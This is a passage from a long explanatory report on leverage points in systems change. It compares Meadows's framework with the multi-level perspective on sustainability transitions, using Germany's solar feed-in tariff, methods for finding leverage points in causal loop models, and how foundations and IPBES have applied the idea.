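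| Group | Labour sharing | Fertiliser |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No change | Still required |
| 2 | Farm advisers support didaro groups, and women have a vote on crops | Still required |
| 3 | No change | Voluntary |
| 4 | Farm advisers support didaro groups, and women have a vote on crops | Voluntary |

The fourth group tests the central claim that linked changes reinforce each other. Suppose that supporting didaro groups alone cuts the share of households that run short of food before the harvest by 4 percentage points, and making fertiliser voluntary alone cuts it by 3. In the fourth group, the share should fall by 7 points if the two effects add up, and by more if the changes reinforce each other. If the result is close to 7, the official can choose between the measures on cost and effect without considering links between them.

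Researchers would need to return after perhaps one, three and five years to record harvests, livestock sales, women's part in decisions and people's views of what farming is for. The order in which these changed would show whether a shallow change had led to a deeper one. They should also record the cost of each measure and keep communities in the study even if the intervention failed there.

An experiment like this can't test the deepest proposal, a new national goal for farming, because all 80 communities have the same national government. To test that, researchers would have to wait for the national policy to change and compare regions that put it into practice at different times.

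## Leverage points compared with the multi-level perspective

A chain of leverage shows which changes support one another, but not when a system is ready for them. In Germany, parliament rejected several proposals to support renewable electricity before passing one in 1990. Such timing is central to the multi-level perspective, a theory of how societies replace one way of meeting a need, such as electricity or transport, with another. The Dutch innovation researcher Frank Geels developed the full version in 2002 from a simpler model by Arie Rip and René Kemp. According to *The Multi-level Perspective on Sustainability Transitions* (Wesche and Hendriks, 2026), the theory has become the dominant approach in research on these transitions.

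### Niches, regimes and landscape

A niche is a protected space where people develop something that could not yet survive in the ordinary market, such as early solar panels or car sharing. Protection may come from subsidies or from enthusiasts who accept high prices and poor performance.

The regime is the established rules, habits and institutions that have grown up around existing technologies. Some researchers use "regime" only for the rules and call the tangible parts, such as power stations, the "system". Regimes resist change for several reasons. Utilities, for example, have already paid for their power stations, their engineers tend to overlook ideas from outside their field, and their lobbyists defend regulations that favour them.

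The landscape consists of outside developments that affect both niche and regime. These can be sudden, such as wars and recessions, or slow, such as cultural or economic trends.

A transition goes through four phases:

1. Outsiders experiment in niches while the regime carries on almost unchanged.
2. The innovation gains a foothold in a small market and settles into a standard design, though it usually still costs more than its established rival.
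3. It breaks through into mainstream markets. This takes both a better or cheaper innovation and outside pressure that opens up the regime.
4. The new system replaces the old one and becomes normal in regulations, professional standards and people's habits.

Geels and Schot (2007) distinguished four pathways. In substitution, an innovation replaces the old technology. In transformation, established companies gradually adjust. In reconfiguration, they add several innovations that slowly change the structure of the existing system. In de-alignment and re-alignment, heavy pressure breaks up the old system and several innovations compete to replace it.

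### Two different kinds of level

| Question | Leverage points | Multi-level perspective |
|---|---|---|
| What is a level? | A kind of feature that someone could change, from numbers to beliefs | How established a practice is, or whether a development comes from outside |
| Does power increase with level? | Yes, according to Meadows | No, change depends on developments at several levels coinciding |
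| When should people act? | The list covers delays inside a system but not when to intervene | When an innovation is ready and the regime is under pressure |
| Who acts? | Anyone who wants to change the system | Particular groups, such as start-ups, utilities, customers and ministries |
| What should a person do first? | Study the system and look beyond the obvious numbers | Find out how mature the alternatives are and how stable the regime is |

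The landscape in the multi-level perspective does not correspond to intent, and niches do not correspond to parameters, although they can seem to because diagrams usually put the landscape at the top and niches at the bottom.

Intent, meaning a system's purpose and the beliefs behind it, overlaps with the landscape in slow cultural trends. But the landscape also includes events that nobody intended, such as the 1986 Chernobyl nuclear accident, which turned many Germans against nuclear power. Many beliefs that Meadows would call a paradigm belong to the regime instead, such as a utility's assumption that electricity comes from large power stations. Intent and the landscape also lead to different advice, because intent is a place to intervene, while people inside a system mostly have to cope with the landscape or take advantage of it. In Cabo Verde, for example, Linnér and Wibeck found citizens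 and politicians trying to cope with shifts in global economic power that a small island state cannot control.

A niche, like the regime, has its own goals, rules, feedback loops and parameters, so being small doesn't make it a parameter itself. German electricity around 2000 shows how the four realms apply to both niche and regime.

| Realm | Renewable energy niche | Regime of large utilities |
|---|---|---|
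| Parameters | Payment per kilowatt-hour | Amount of money already invested in power stations |
| Feedbacks | More production lowers costs, which increases demand | Large scale keeps costs low, which protects sales |
| Design | A law obliging utilities to buy renewable electricity | Close relations between utilities and policymakers |
| Intent | Showing that alternatives to nuclear power work | Growth based on large power stations |

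### German solar power and the feed-in tariff

After Chernobyl, some farmers, environmentalists and anti-nuclear activists put up wind turbines, but renewable electricity was still expensive. The 1990 law, which passed while the government was preoccupied with reunification, required utilities to buy renewable electricity at 90% of the retail price. Few people expected the law to have much effect. In 1994 the environment minister, Angela Merkel, thought it unlikely that renewables would ever supply more than 4% of Germany's electricity.

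The price made onshore wind profitable but was too low for solar. In 2000 a coalition of Social Democrats and Greens introduced the Renewable Energy Act, which guaranteed fixed payments, called feed-in tariffs, for 20 years and varied the rate according to how mature each technology was.

The tariff drove a reinforcing loop. Payments encouraged people to buy panels, manufacturers produced more and learned to make them more cheaply, and lower prices attracted more buyers. If the cost falls by 20% each time the total number of panels ever made doubles, a panel costs about a third of its original price after five doublings.

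A fixed payment makes this loop stronger. If the tariff is 40 cents per kilowatt-hour and solar electricity costs 35 cents to produce, the owner makes 5 cents. Once the cost falls to 25 cents, a new owner on the same tariff makes 15 cents. Similarly, panel prices fell faster than the tariff after 2006, and households and farmers rushed to install panels. Wesche and Hendriks report that the German solar industry's sales grew from €201 million in 2000 to €7 billion in 2008.

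Other countries copied the tariff (Clean Energy Wire, *Small rooftop solar to keep guaranteed feed-in payments under tentative coalition deal*, 2026), so the loop extended far beyond Germany. Between 2010 and 2020, the average cost of electricity from large solar plants worldwide fell by 85%. It is unclear how much of this fall Germany caused, because research, cheaper finance and Chinese mass production also contributed. German electricity customers helped to pay for the fall in costs, but cheap Chinese panels drove many German manufacturers into bankruptcy.

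The boom also set off a balancing loop. Customers paid for the tariffs through a surcharge, which rose from 1.3 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2009 to 6.24 cents in 2014. For a household using 3,000 kilowatt-hours a year, that is an increase from €39 to €187. Utilities and the economics ministry used the rising cost to argue against the policy. The government cut the tariffs several times and from 2017 moved larger projects to auctions.

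Renewables supplied 3.6% of German electricity in 1990 and 44.6% in 2022. In the first nine months of 2026, they covered about 61% of demand.

The tariff for small rooftop solar systems is still in dispute. The economy minister, Katherina Reiche, argues that these systems are now profitable without it and proposed in July 2026 to phase it out. The solar industry wants to keep it, but also stresses that new systems need little support. A typical family home needs about 0.8 cents per kilowatt-hour, according to an analysis cited in Clean Energy Wire's *Solar lobby, industry and NGOs make last push to shape Germany's renewables reform* (2026). On 30 November the governing parties' parliamentary groups agreed to continue the support for five more years, according to taz's *Einigung bei Energiegesetzen* (2026). The parties were still negotiating over the wider reform in early December, according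 to Clean Energy Wire's *Q&A* (2026).

### Which framework explains it better

Meadows's ranking alone explains this case poorly. A payment per kilowatt-hour is a parameter, the weakest of her twelve leverage points, yet it helped to transform an industry. Her exception for parameters that set off something higher on the list covers the case, but only in hindsight. The policy also needed the duty to buy renewable electricity and the 20-year guarantee, which were rules (number 5 on her list). But the rate still mattered. Under the 1990 law, utilities already had to buy solar electricity, and few people found it worth producing.

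Meadows's account of feedback does much better, because it explains why a price could have such a large effect, why the boom exceeded expectations, and why the growing bill then slowed it down.

But feedback between price and cost does not explain why the policy survived. In 1997 utilities persuaded the government to propose lower tariffs. Environmental groups, farmers, metalworkers and churches protested, and parliament rejected the cut. Some of these defenders owed their strength to the tariff, which had helped to create a wind turbine industry in northern Germany. The utilities paid little attention to renewables because they were busy with mergers and later with new coal and gas plants. In 2010 they produced only 6.5% of the country's renewable electricity. After the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011, the government set higher targets for renewables and abandoned its plan to keep nuclear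 plants running longer.

The multi-level perspective better explains the transition as a whole, because so much depended on timing and on conflict between particular groups. The leverage points framework more clearly explains the loop between price and cost, which was one part of the transition.

The order of events also counts against the view that a system's intent has to change first. The 2011 target was 80% renewable electricity by 2050, and the government now aims for 80% by 2030. National goals became more ambitious after it was clear from the price that more was possible. But activists in the niche had wanted an alternative to nuclear power from the start, so their intent, rather than the whole system's, mattered early on.

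The multi-level perspective can also be made to fit events in hindsight. Wesche and Hendriks classify the 1998 election of the Social Democrats and Greens as a landscape shock, although German voters chose that government and it then wrote the electricity system's rules. If analysts can assign any helpful event to the landscape, the theory will fit almost any history. Critics have called the landscape a residual category for this reason, and Geels answers this objection, among others, in *The multi-level perspective on sustainability transitions: responses to seven criticisms*.

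### Attempts to combine the two

*Unlocking and accelerating transformations to the SDGs* combines leverage points with the phases of a transition. It shows change as two curves, one rising for the new system and one falling for the old. Where resistance is strong, it recommends weakening the balancing loops that stabilise the old system and strengthening the reinforcing loops that help the new one. The German tariff did some of both. Solar and wind power cost almost nothing to produce once the equipment is in place, so they lowered wholesale electricity prices and reduced the earnings of coal and gas plants.

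*Configurations of leverage points for the deliberate acceleration of ideal-type transition pathways*, a 2025 study of the EU food system by Kiel, Candel and colleagues, matches the four realms to Geels and Schot's four pathways. In its scheme, substitution needs changes to parameters and feedbacks. Transformation and reconfiguration also need changes to design, and only the de-alignment and re-alignment pathway needs a change of intent. Parameters matter in every pathway, which challenges the idea that serious change must begin with paradigms.

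Their examples show how hard the matching is. They treat the replacement of CFCs, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, as a shallow transition. But it depended on the Montreal Protocol, an international agreement to phase the chemicals out. That agreement is a rule, and rules are deep in the four-realm scheme. They illustrate the deepest pathway with an electricity transition in which companies lose faith in fossil fuels and adopt new goals, and subsidies follow. But in Germany the subsidies came first, and the large utilities were still investing in coal and gas years later.

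Kiel and colleagues then held five focus groups, each with 5 to 10 experts from places such as the European Commission, research institutes, food producers and campaign groups. The participants suggested 99 innovations, and each group chose one and discussed how to spread it. One choice was true cost accounting, in which food prices reflect damage to health and nature. To support it, participants recommended higher taxes on pesticides (parameters), a gradual end to harmful farm subsidies (feedbacks) and trade agreements requiring similar production standards (design). The researchers classed the gradual end to subsidies as a feedback because it controls the pace of change.

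None of the five innovations fitted the substitution pathway, and Kiel and colleagues conclude that shallow approaches appear inadequate. The study can't establish this, because participants cast half their votes for depth, which favoured deep innovations, and the researchers then assigned the pathways using a scheme that already links deep innovations to deep leverage points. To complete the match in three of the six resulting plans, they added a leverage point that participants had mentioned but not recommended. The plans are informed suggestions about what to combine, and Kiel and colleagues say they are not a definitive roadmap.

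### Agency and power

Early critics of the multi-level perspective said it lacked agency. Phrases such as "the niche matures" and "the regime opens up" can leave out who does the work and who tries to stop it. Researchers have since studied the roles of politicians, users, community groups and companies in more detail. They have also corrected a tendency to cast outsiders as heroes and established companies as obstacles. Large companies can speed up a transition once they commit their money and skills to it. The German utility E.ON did so in 2014, when it split in two and one company concentrated on renewables, grids and services, but only after its old business was in trouble.

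Leverage points have met a similar objection. *Unlocking and accelerating transformations to the SDGs* reports the criticism that systems approaches lack a social science perspective and need to draw on research into how policies and societies change. Meadows did write about power, but her list doesn't show who can act on a given leverage point or who will resist. In the German dispute, the solar industry and the main industrial lobby, which wants the support cut, both say they want to lower the cost of the electricity system, and classifying the tariff as a parameter doesn't settle who should pay.

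Power may also explain why shallow changes often spread faster. Wesche and Hendriks observe that the innovations now spreading quickly, such as solar panels and electric cars, are mostly technologies that don't require an overhaul of existing systems. Deeper changes, such as car sharing, have stayed small because they are more disruptive and suit established companies, policymakers and most consumers less well. Wesche and Hendriks suggest studying when a rapid change in one part of a system forces changes elsewhere, instead of repeating calls for deeper change. Germany may be an example, because so much new solar and wind capacity now needs a grid connection that the governing parties are negotiating the connection rules together with the tariff.

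## How to find the leverage points of a particular system

Anyone with Meadows's list can classify a place to intervene as a parameter or a rule in a few minutes, but finding out which places matter in a particular system takes much longer, because it requires studying how the parts affect each other. The list would not have helped Germans in 1990 foresee how much a payment per kilowatt-hour would change their electricity supply.

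### Drawing the loops

Most studies begin with a causal loop diagram, a drawing of what people think causes what. An arrow runs from each cause to its effect. A plus sign means the two change in the same direction, and a minus sign means they change in opposite directions. As *The Young Adult Sleep model* explains, a plus sign can also simply mean that the effect ends up higher than it would otherwise have been. So better bus services can have a positive effect on passenger numbers even in a year when those numbers fall.

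Arrows that lead back to their starting point form a feedback loop. The loop is balancing if it has an odd number of minus signs, and reinforcing otherwise. The loop in which congestion discourages driving has one minus sign, so it is balancing. The loop between bus fares and bus service has only plus signs, so it is reinforcing.

Researchers often draw these diagrams with people who work in the system. One example is Mandala, a research project on the food system of Birmingham, a British city of more than 1.1 million people. Sawyer, Parsons and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a collaborative interdisciplinary systems approach to urban food system transformation*, describe how the team worked:

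1. **Divide the system.** The researchers split it into five parts, such as grocery shops and institutional catering, and invited 42 people from the city's food system to take part.
2. **Agree on the outcome.** They wanted people to eat a healthier and more sustainable diet.
3. **Draft a diagram of each part.** They used interviews, published evidence and their own knowledge, and software located the loops.
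4. **Correct the diagrams** in workshops and conversations with local people.
5. **Look for leverage points.** Participants discussed which loops contributed most to the outcome, which factors influenced many others, and whether anyone in Birmingham could change them.
6. **Choose interventions** by their likely effect, the evidence for them, their cost and feasibility, and their fit with existing policy.

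In institutional catering, the team cut 34 ideas to 17, then to 10, and finally chose two: more plant-based menus in a hospital, and a study of the costs and benefits of alternatives to universal free school meals. The team considered cost and feasibility as well as likely effect, so the choice was closer to one based on expected leverage than to a ranking by depth.

The fifth step depends most on judgement. Sawyer and colleagues write that there is "no standardized, widely accepted method" for finding leverage points qualitatively. In the catering diagram, for example, the team considered the menu a possible leverage point because it had links to many other factors. Those links are a good reason to look at menus, but they don't show that changing menus would achieve more than changing something else.

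The team's early choices also affected the result. At the workshop on community food, people corrected links and labels in the researchers' draft, but nobody proposed a very different picture. Sawyer and colleagues think that involving local people earlier might have produced a picture that more people agreed on. Mandala is still evaluating its interventions, so it is too early to tell whether the process found good ones.

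### What the arrows leave out

Matthiessen and colleagues discussed their 17-element map of antimicrobial resistance with other scientists. In the map's central loop, using antibiotics makes bacteria more resistant, and doctors respond by prescribing other antibiotics, which encourages more resistance.

They identified three possible leverage points: infection and malnutrition, intensive animal farming, and "available resources", which include clean water, sanitation and knowledge. They judged resources the most effective and infection and malnutrition the least. They acknowledge that the map's arrows don't show the size of an effect, so nobody can tell from the map how much antibiotic use would fall if hygiene improved. They still conclude that the map can predict the relative effects of interventions, but it is hard to see how, since comparing two effects requires at least a rough idea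 of the size of each.

Clean water may well be the best defence against resistance, but the classification does not show this either. Matthiessen and colleagues call available resources a deep leverage point, but water pipes and sewage works are physical structure, which is shallow in the four-realm scheme.

A diagram that shows links but not their strengths can be misleading. Suppose factor A has four links to an outcome, each of which passes on 0.1 times any change in A, while factor B has one link, which passes on 2 times any change in B. Someone counting links would choose A, but raising A by one unit raises the outcome by only 0.4, while raising B by one unit raises it by 2. If two of A's links are negative, they cancel the other two, and changing A has no effect on the outcome.

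### Network measures

Many researchers nevertheless look for leverage points by counting. *A systems approach to understanding injury care in LMICs using causal loop diagrams*, a 2026 study of low- and middle-income countries, counts how many loops each factor belongs to. Others use centrality, a set of measures that social scientists developed to study networks of people. A factor has high betweenness centrality if it often lies on the shortest route between two others, and high closeness centrality if its routes to the others are short. In the chain A → B → C, B has the highest betweenness because the only route from A to C goes through it.

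These measures are popular because software calculates them from the diagram alone and always produces a ranking. *Using network analysis to identify leverage points based on causal loop diagrams* (Crielaard, Quax and colleagues, 2023) found 29 papers that used network analysis in this way, 22 of them published since 2021, and concluded that the practice leads to false inference.

To test it, Crielaard and colleagues took a diagram of how body weight and social norms affect each other. What people regard as a normal weight influences how much they eat and exercise, and the resulting weights influence what people regard as normal. The researchers redrew the diagram in four other defensible ways, for example by adding intermediate steps or merging two loops. In one version they only removed a factor equal to the difference between two others, so simulations based on the original and redrawn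 diagrams would give identical results.

Crielaard and colleagues calculated betweenness and closeness for all five diagrams, both with one-way arrows and with two-way links. Three of the four measures gave inconsistent rankings. On one of them, the social norm ranked above individual weight in the original diagram but below it after they added intermediate steps. A health department using this measure might therefore run a community campaign or help individuals change their diets, depending on how much detail the diagram included. The fourth measure, closeness with one-way arrows, was mostly consistent, but the researchers suspect this was a coincidence.

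Even a consistent ranking could be wrong, because these measures ignore whether each link is positive or negative. They also assume that influence takes the shortest route, but a rise in food prices, for example, spreads along every route at once, and some of its effects may cancel others. The measures don't show whether two interventions would strengthen or weaken each other. Ranking factors is also unlikely to find many of the places on Meadows's list, such as feedback loops, rules and goals, because they are not single factors in a diagram.

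*Mapping the multicausality of Alzheimer's disease through group model building*, however, reports that the ranking of factors by centrality changed little when the diagram contained small errors or when three factors were left out. A few wrong arrows may matter less than choices about how much detail to include. But this stability doesn't show that the ranking is correct.

*Screening potential leverage points in complex systems* proposes using centrality more modestly, to help shortlist candidates for testing by simulation. This is easier to defend, but a shortlist based on counting links could still exclude factor B before anyone tests it.

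### Simulation and sensitivity tests

To estimate the size of effects, modellers turn the diagram into a simulation. They decide which factors are stocks and which are flows, write an equation for each flow, and fill in the numbers from data or expert estimates. They then check that the model reproduces past behaviour before using it to test interventions. *Participatory Problem Formulation for Fairer Machine Learning Through Community Based System Dynamics* (2020) points out that it is extremely difficult to picture behaviour over time from a static diagram.

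Feedback loops are the main reason that the factor with the largest initial effect may not have the largest lasting effect. If people respond to a rise in factor B by pushing it 90% of the way back, its lasting effect on the outcome falls from 2 to 0.2, which is less than factor A's 0.4.

In a sensitivity test, the modeller changes one number at a time and records how much the result changes. The results can be misleading, as in the fishery where boats take a fixed share of the stock. The table gives the effect of raising that share by a tenth from three starting values.

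| Change in the share | Long-run catch before | Long-run catch after |
|---|---|---|
| 10% to 11% | 75 | about 80 |
| 20% to 22% | 100 | 99 |
| 30% to 33% | 75 | about 58 |

The same parameter change helps, makes almost no difference or does serious harm, depending on the fishery's starting condition. An analyst who tested it only at 20% would conclude that the share hardly matters. Sensitivity tests therefore need to cover a range of starting conditions, and both single and combined changes.

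Many groups can draw a diagram but lack the data for a simulation. *Diagrams-to-Dynamics (D2D)* describes a method for them. The user labels each factor as a stock or another type, and the software simulates interventions under many assumptions about the strength of the links. In a comparison based on one diagram, the method matched the results of a model built from data more closely than centrality did. This is encouraging, but the method needs testing on more systems.

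### Which loop dominates

A large model can contain so many loops that even its builders can't see why it behaves as it does. Loop-dominance analysis measures how much each loop contributes to that behavior at a given time.

Without fishing, the fish stock has two loops. In the reinforcing loop, more fish produce more young. In the balancing loop, more fish mean more crowding, which slows growth. With the equation used earlier, 0.4N(1 − N/1000), one extra fish always adds 0.4 fish a year through breeding and takes away 0.0008N through crowding. The two effects are equal at 500 fish. As the stock rises, growth speeds up until that point because the reinforcing loop dominates, then slows because the balancing loop does.

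The system's structure stays the same throughout, so no one could find the change of dominance by looking at the arrows. *Finding the Loops that Matter* (Eberlein and Schoenberg, 2020) makes the same point about larger models, where different loops are important at different times and analysing the structure alone can't identify which loops are important at a given time.

*Understanding model behavior using loops that matter* (Schoenberg, Davidsen and Eberlein, 2019) presents a method that scores every arrow at each moment of a simulation. Suppose congestion rose by 10 units, and would have risen by 6 if only the number of cars had changed. The arrow from cars to congestion then scores 0.6. A loop's score is the product of its arrows' scores. A loop, or a group of loops, is dominant if it accounts for at least half of the change in all the connected stocks over the chosen period.

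An older method uses eigenvalues. The behaviour of a linear model is a mixture of basic patterns, such as growth, decay and oscillation, and each pattern has an eigenvalue, a number that sets how fast it grows or fades. The method measures how much this number changes when a loop becomes slightly stronger. In a population with a birth rate of 3% and a death rate of 1%, the eigenvalue is the growth rate, 2%. Making the birth loop 1% stronger raises the birth rate to 3.03% and the growth rate to 2.03%, so growth is 1.5% faster. Making the death loop 1% stronger slows growth by 0.5%, so the birth loop has three times as much influence.

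Each method has limits. Eigenvalue analysis requires advanced mathematics and, in its current form, models without sudden jumps. Schoenberg and colleagues describe a researcher who had to remove a stock and rewrite equations before he could analyse his model, which altered its results. Their own method works on the original equations, but *Seamlessly Integrating Loops That Matter into Model Development and Analysis* (2020) acknowledges that it can't identify the dominant loops in a system at equilibrium, where nothing is changing. This matters to reformers because balancing loops may be holding a system that resists change in place. An analyst can disturb the simulated system and see which loops bring it back.

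The score also leaves out constants. A fixed tax rate scores zero because it doesn't change during the simulation, even if it determines how strong a loop is. After finding the dominant loop, the analyst still has to work out which parameter or rule would alter it. Hayward and Roach, in *A Comparison of Loop Dominance Methods*, note that few modellers use these methods and suggest this is partly because the meaning of the measures is unclear.

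### What the modellers left out

Meadows developed the list from decades of system modelling, but *Places to intervene in a model*, a paper for the 2026 system dynamics conference, reports that it is largely absent from modellers' literature. The paper uses the twelve places to classify changes made to models in response to stakeholders' comments. It finds that the changes moved from deep to shallow over a project, with early comments laying the foundations of the model and later ones leading mostly to refinements.

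This order is partly unavoidable, since nobody can adjust a number in a model before deciding what the model should contain. But it means that people who join late can correct details without changing the basic picture, much as in Birmingham. It also limits every method of analysis. If a traffic model includes roads and tolls but not the planning rules that put homes far from jobs, no sensitivity test will identify those rules as a leverage point.

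The same problem can make a model appear to confirm Meadows's ranking. *Can systems thinking help identify leverage points for scaling up sustainable food systems?* describes a model that predicted less systemic change in a sustainable future than in one based on fossil fuels, because the experts who supplied its assumptions had not named deep leverage points among the factors most likely to change. This result shows only what the experts expected to change, not what deeper interventions would achieve, but the researchers took it as support for Meadows's view that people should aim deeper. *What is System Dynamics Modeling?* (2023) warns more generally that a model can mislead people if its builders do not explain where its causal assumptions came from and how confident they are in them.

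### How often teams and methods agree

Drawing a diagram together seems to bring people's views closer. In *Assessing the efficacy of group model building workshops in an applied setting*, Valcourt, Walters and colleagues (2020) compared diagrams from community workshops with what participants had said in interviews beforehand. People who had worked together agreed more about the factors, links and feedback. They may have learned from each other, or a few confident people may have persuaded the rest. Their agreement doesn't show that another group would draw the same diagram. The Alzheimer's researchers thought that a different group of experts might not reproduce theirs.

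Agreement between methods depends on what they analyse. Kampmann and Oliva (2006), in *Loop eigenvalue elasticity analysis*, tried the eigenvalue method on three models. Where short-lived changes mattered, it was about as informative as another method, which traces the chain of causes that most influences a stock. Such methods start from the same equations, so some agreement is expected. For centrality, Crielaard and colleagues found that the one-way and two-way versions of the same measure agreed on only 2 of 10 rankings.

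Nobody seems to have measured how often separate teams studying the same real system choose the same leverage points. Researchers are still working out how to compare two diagrams, and *Measuring Similarity in Causal Graphs* (2025) develops measures for this. In the meantime, an organisation could ask two teams to draw small diagrams independently instead of paying one team for a large one. Places that both teams chose would deserve testing first, and disagreements would show where more evidence is needed.

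### When the direction is uncertain

People can find a leverage point and still push it the wrong way, as Forrester feared. Suppose the boats in the fishery take 20% of the stock each year, and the manager thinks a small stock is equally likely to grow by 50% or 30% a year. The table shows how changing that share would affect the long-run catch.

| New share | If the growth rate is 50% | If the growth rate is 30% | Average |
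|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 15 fish fewer | 8 fish more | 3 fish fewer |
| 25% | 5 fish more | 25 fish fewer | 10 fish fewer |

On average, either change reduces the catch, so the manager should leave the share alone for now and count the fish. At a share of 20%, the stock settles at 600 if the growth rate is 50% and at about 333 if it is 30%, so a reasonably accurate count would show whether to raise or lower the share. Here, better information (number 6 on Meadows's list) makes it safe to change a parameter (number 12).

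When there are more unknowns, modellers can vary their assumptions systematically and see which conclusions hold throughout. *Exploratory Modelling of Multi-System Transformation Pathways from Real-World Data* (2026) calls this exploratory modelling. The uncertainty matters little if an intervention helps under nearly all plausible assumptions, but if whether it helps or harms depends on one assumption, that assumption is the one to investigate.

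Where nobody can measure the missing number, a small, reversible trial may be the best way to learn which direction to push, provided it lasts longer than the system's delays. If the growth rate is 30% and the manager raises the share of the stock caught each year from 20% to 25%, the catch rises from 67 to 83 in the first year, then falls, eventually to 42. A one-year trial would therefore wrongly suggest that the larger share gives a larger catch in the long run.

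## What funders and international assessments have done with the idea

Finding the leverage points of even one system can take months of workshops and simulation. Charitable foundations and international panels deal with many systems at once, and some use simpler frameworks that borrow from Meadows's list. These frameworks may change what the organizations fund or recommend, or only how they describe it.

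### Six conditions on three levels

*The Water of Systems Change* (Kania, Kramer and Senge, 2018) describes six conditions that keep a social problem in place. Kania and Kramer worked at FSG, a consulting firm, and Senge is a management writer known for *The Fifth Discipline*. The title comes from a story in which one fish asks another how the water is, and the other asks what water is. They argue that foundations similarly pay for good programmes but overlook the policies, power and beliefs around those programmes.

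They sort the conditions into three levels by how easily people can see them, and regard the least visible level as the most transformative.

| Level | Condition | What it covers | Closest of Meadows's places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit | Policies | Rules and priorities of governments and organisations | 5 rules, sometimes 3 goals |
| Explicit | Practices | Procedures, guidelines and shared habits | 5 rules, mostly informal ones |
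| Explicit | Resource flows | Who gets money, staff, information and infrastructure | 12 numbers, 10 physical structure, 6 information flows |
| Semi-explicit | Relationships and connections | How well people communicate, especially across divides | 6 information flows |
| Semi-explicit | Power dynamics | Who makes decisions and who has influence | 5 rules, 4 self-organisation |
| Implicit | Mental models | Deeply held beliefs and assumptions | 2 paradigm |

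Kania and colleagues credit Meadows as an inspiration but do not match their list to hers, so the last column is approximate. Paradigms rank high in both lists, but rules rank lower in theirs than in hers. The four-realm scheme treats a new law as a deep intervention, while Kania and colleagues place it at the level they call structural rather than transformative.

None of the six conditions is specifically about feedback loops, delays or buffers. The paper mentions that conditions can reinforce or counteract each other, but a foundation that used only their headings would have little reason to ask how strong a feedback loop is or how long a change will take.

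Another toolkit, the *Systems Grantmaking Resource Guide*, comes from Management Assistance Group and Grantmakers for Effective Organizations, which both advise funders. It includes a tool for mapping who has power over a problem, so that a funder can decide whether to influence those people or help others gain power. Kania and colleagues describe a funder that did this kind of analysis with its grantees because poor diet was holding back young schoolchildren. The analysis helped them identify a specific decision, the school board's choice of lunch supplier, and led to a campaign to make the board change it. Thousands of children got more nutritious meals.

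### What foundations funded

The main example in *The Water of Systems Change* is Building Healthy Communities, a ten-year, $1 billion initiative that the California Endowment, a health foundation, began in 2010. It aimed to improve young people's health in 14 places with some of California's worst health inequalities. If all the money had gone to those places, each would have received about $7 million a year.

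The foundation started with four intended results, ten outcomes and a chart of how its activities would produce them. After residents criticised this plan, it adopted three new goals: to build residents' power, to pass policies that protect health, and to change how people talk about what makes a community healthy. It trained young people to speak in public and paid them stipends, ran a media campaign against school suspensions, and launched a fund that attracted $200 million of private money for selling fresh food in inner cities. When residents complained that its staff still had too much power over funding, it set up another fund that let communities choose the grants.

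These were real changes in what a foundation paid for and who decided. But the six conditions can't have caused them, because the initiative began eight years before the paper appeared, and the change of strategy followed complaints from residents. Kania and colleagues report more than 100 policy victories in the first five years, but they give no figures on whether young people became healthier or whether foundations in general now make longer grants.

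Their example from Los Angeles has a similar limitation, because its figures measure money promised and not how many people found homes. The city controlled housing and the county controlled social services, and the two had never worked together on homelessness. The Conrad N. Hilton Foundation brought together their staff, who produced a joint plan. The city agreed to borrow $1.2 billion for 10,000 homes, and the county agreed to raise $355 million a year for services. This was far more than the foundation's own grants, so the leverage was considerable if the meetings led to these commitments.

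### Evaluations of collective impact

The largest evaluation concerns "collective impact", an earlier idea from FSG. In 2011 Kania and Kramer gave that name to a way of organising charities, businesses and public agencies around one problem. Participants agree on an agenda, measure progress in the same way, coordinate their activities and keep in touch, while a central "backbone" organisation supports them.

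*When Collective Impact Has an Impact* (Stachowiak, Akey and colleagues, 2018) examined 25 collective impact initiatives in the United States and Canada. In 20 of them, it found measurable improvements for the people or places they aimed to help. Of the 25 initiatives, 96% had added or changed services, 76% had improved working practices and 60% had changed policies.

The researchers used process tracing, which tests each step of an explanation against rival ones, to look more closely at eight initiatives. In three cases they found no plausible alternative explanation for the improvement. In the other five, they judged that the initiative was necessary but not sufficient. One of the three was in Milwaukee, where the birth rate among girls aged 15 to 17 fell by about two thirds between 2006 and 2015. Schools there had expanded sex education, and contraception had become easier to get. Teenage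 births were falling nationally too, but the researchers concluded that Milwaukee's rate had fallen further.

The result of 20 out of 25 isn't a success rate, because the researchers chose initiatives that had run for over three years and could plausibly show results. They drew these from more than 200 submissions, some from the initiatives themselves. They selected the eight partly because each already had a plausible link to a verified improvement. Most of the evidence came from insiders, and the researchers didn't compare the initiatives with places that had tackled the same problem differently.

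One of the eight shows why a comparison matters. A coalition in rural Massachusetts worked to reduce teenage substance use, which fell, but the coalition itself attributed about 80% of the variation in that decline to state and national trends.

The study's results also count weakly against the view that deeper changes, such as those to rules, achieve more than changes to resources. The three initiatives with the strongest evidence tended to concentrate on data and funding, while the other five more often concentrated on political will and policy. But eight cases are too few to support a ranking, and the effects of a new service may be easier to trace than those of a new law.

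Stachowiak and colleagues say they were not trying to prove causation. The Aspen Institute Forum for Community Solutions, a partner in the body that commissioned the study, nevertheless announced it under the headline *Collective Impact Produces Real Changes in the Lives of Real People*.

Other evaluations are no more conclusive. In *Building Impact A Closer Look at Local*, Riehl, Henig and colleagues (2019) studied eight education initiatives through more than 290 interviews and observations and concluded that they "show promise". *Evaluating Collective Impact Initiatives* reviewed 18 studies and found that the most common design looked at how an initiative operated. Most of the studies collected data at a single point in time, so their data can't show whether a change lasts.

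### How IPBES adopted levers and leverage points

The Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES) assesses research on nature for about 150 member governments. Its 2019 global assessment called for transformative change, which it defined as a reorganisation of technology, economy and society, including paradigms, goals and values. The summary, which 132 governments approved, lists five levers and eight leverage points.

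*Levers and leverage points for pathways to sustainability* (Chan, Boyd and colleagues, 2020) explains how the lists were made. Twenty-two experts from 14 countries each proposed their own lists. They then revised the results using published scenarios for six problems, such as feeding people without damaging nature, and three rounds of peer review.

A lever, in their usage, is a means of intervening at a leverage point. The levers are incentives and capacity building, coordination across sectors and jurisdictions, pre-emptive action, adaptive decision-making, and environmental law. The leverage points are:

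1. visions of a good life that depend less on consumption
2. total consumption and waste
3. values of responsibility that people already hold but seldom act on
4. inequality
5. justice and inclusion in conservation
6. the damage that trade and consumption cause in distant places
7. technology, innovation and investment
8. education and the sharing of knowledge

Ending a subsidy that keeps beef cheap, for instance, would apply the first lever (incentives) at the second leverage point (consumption).

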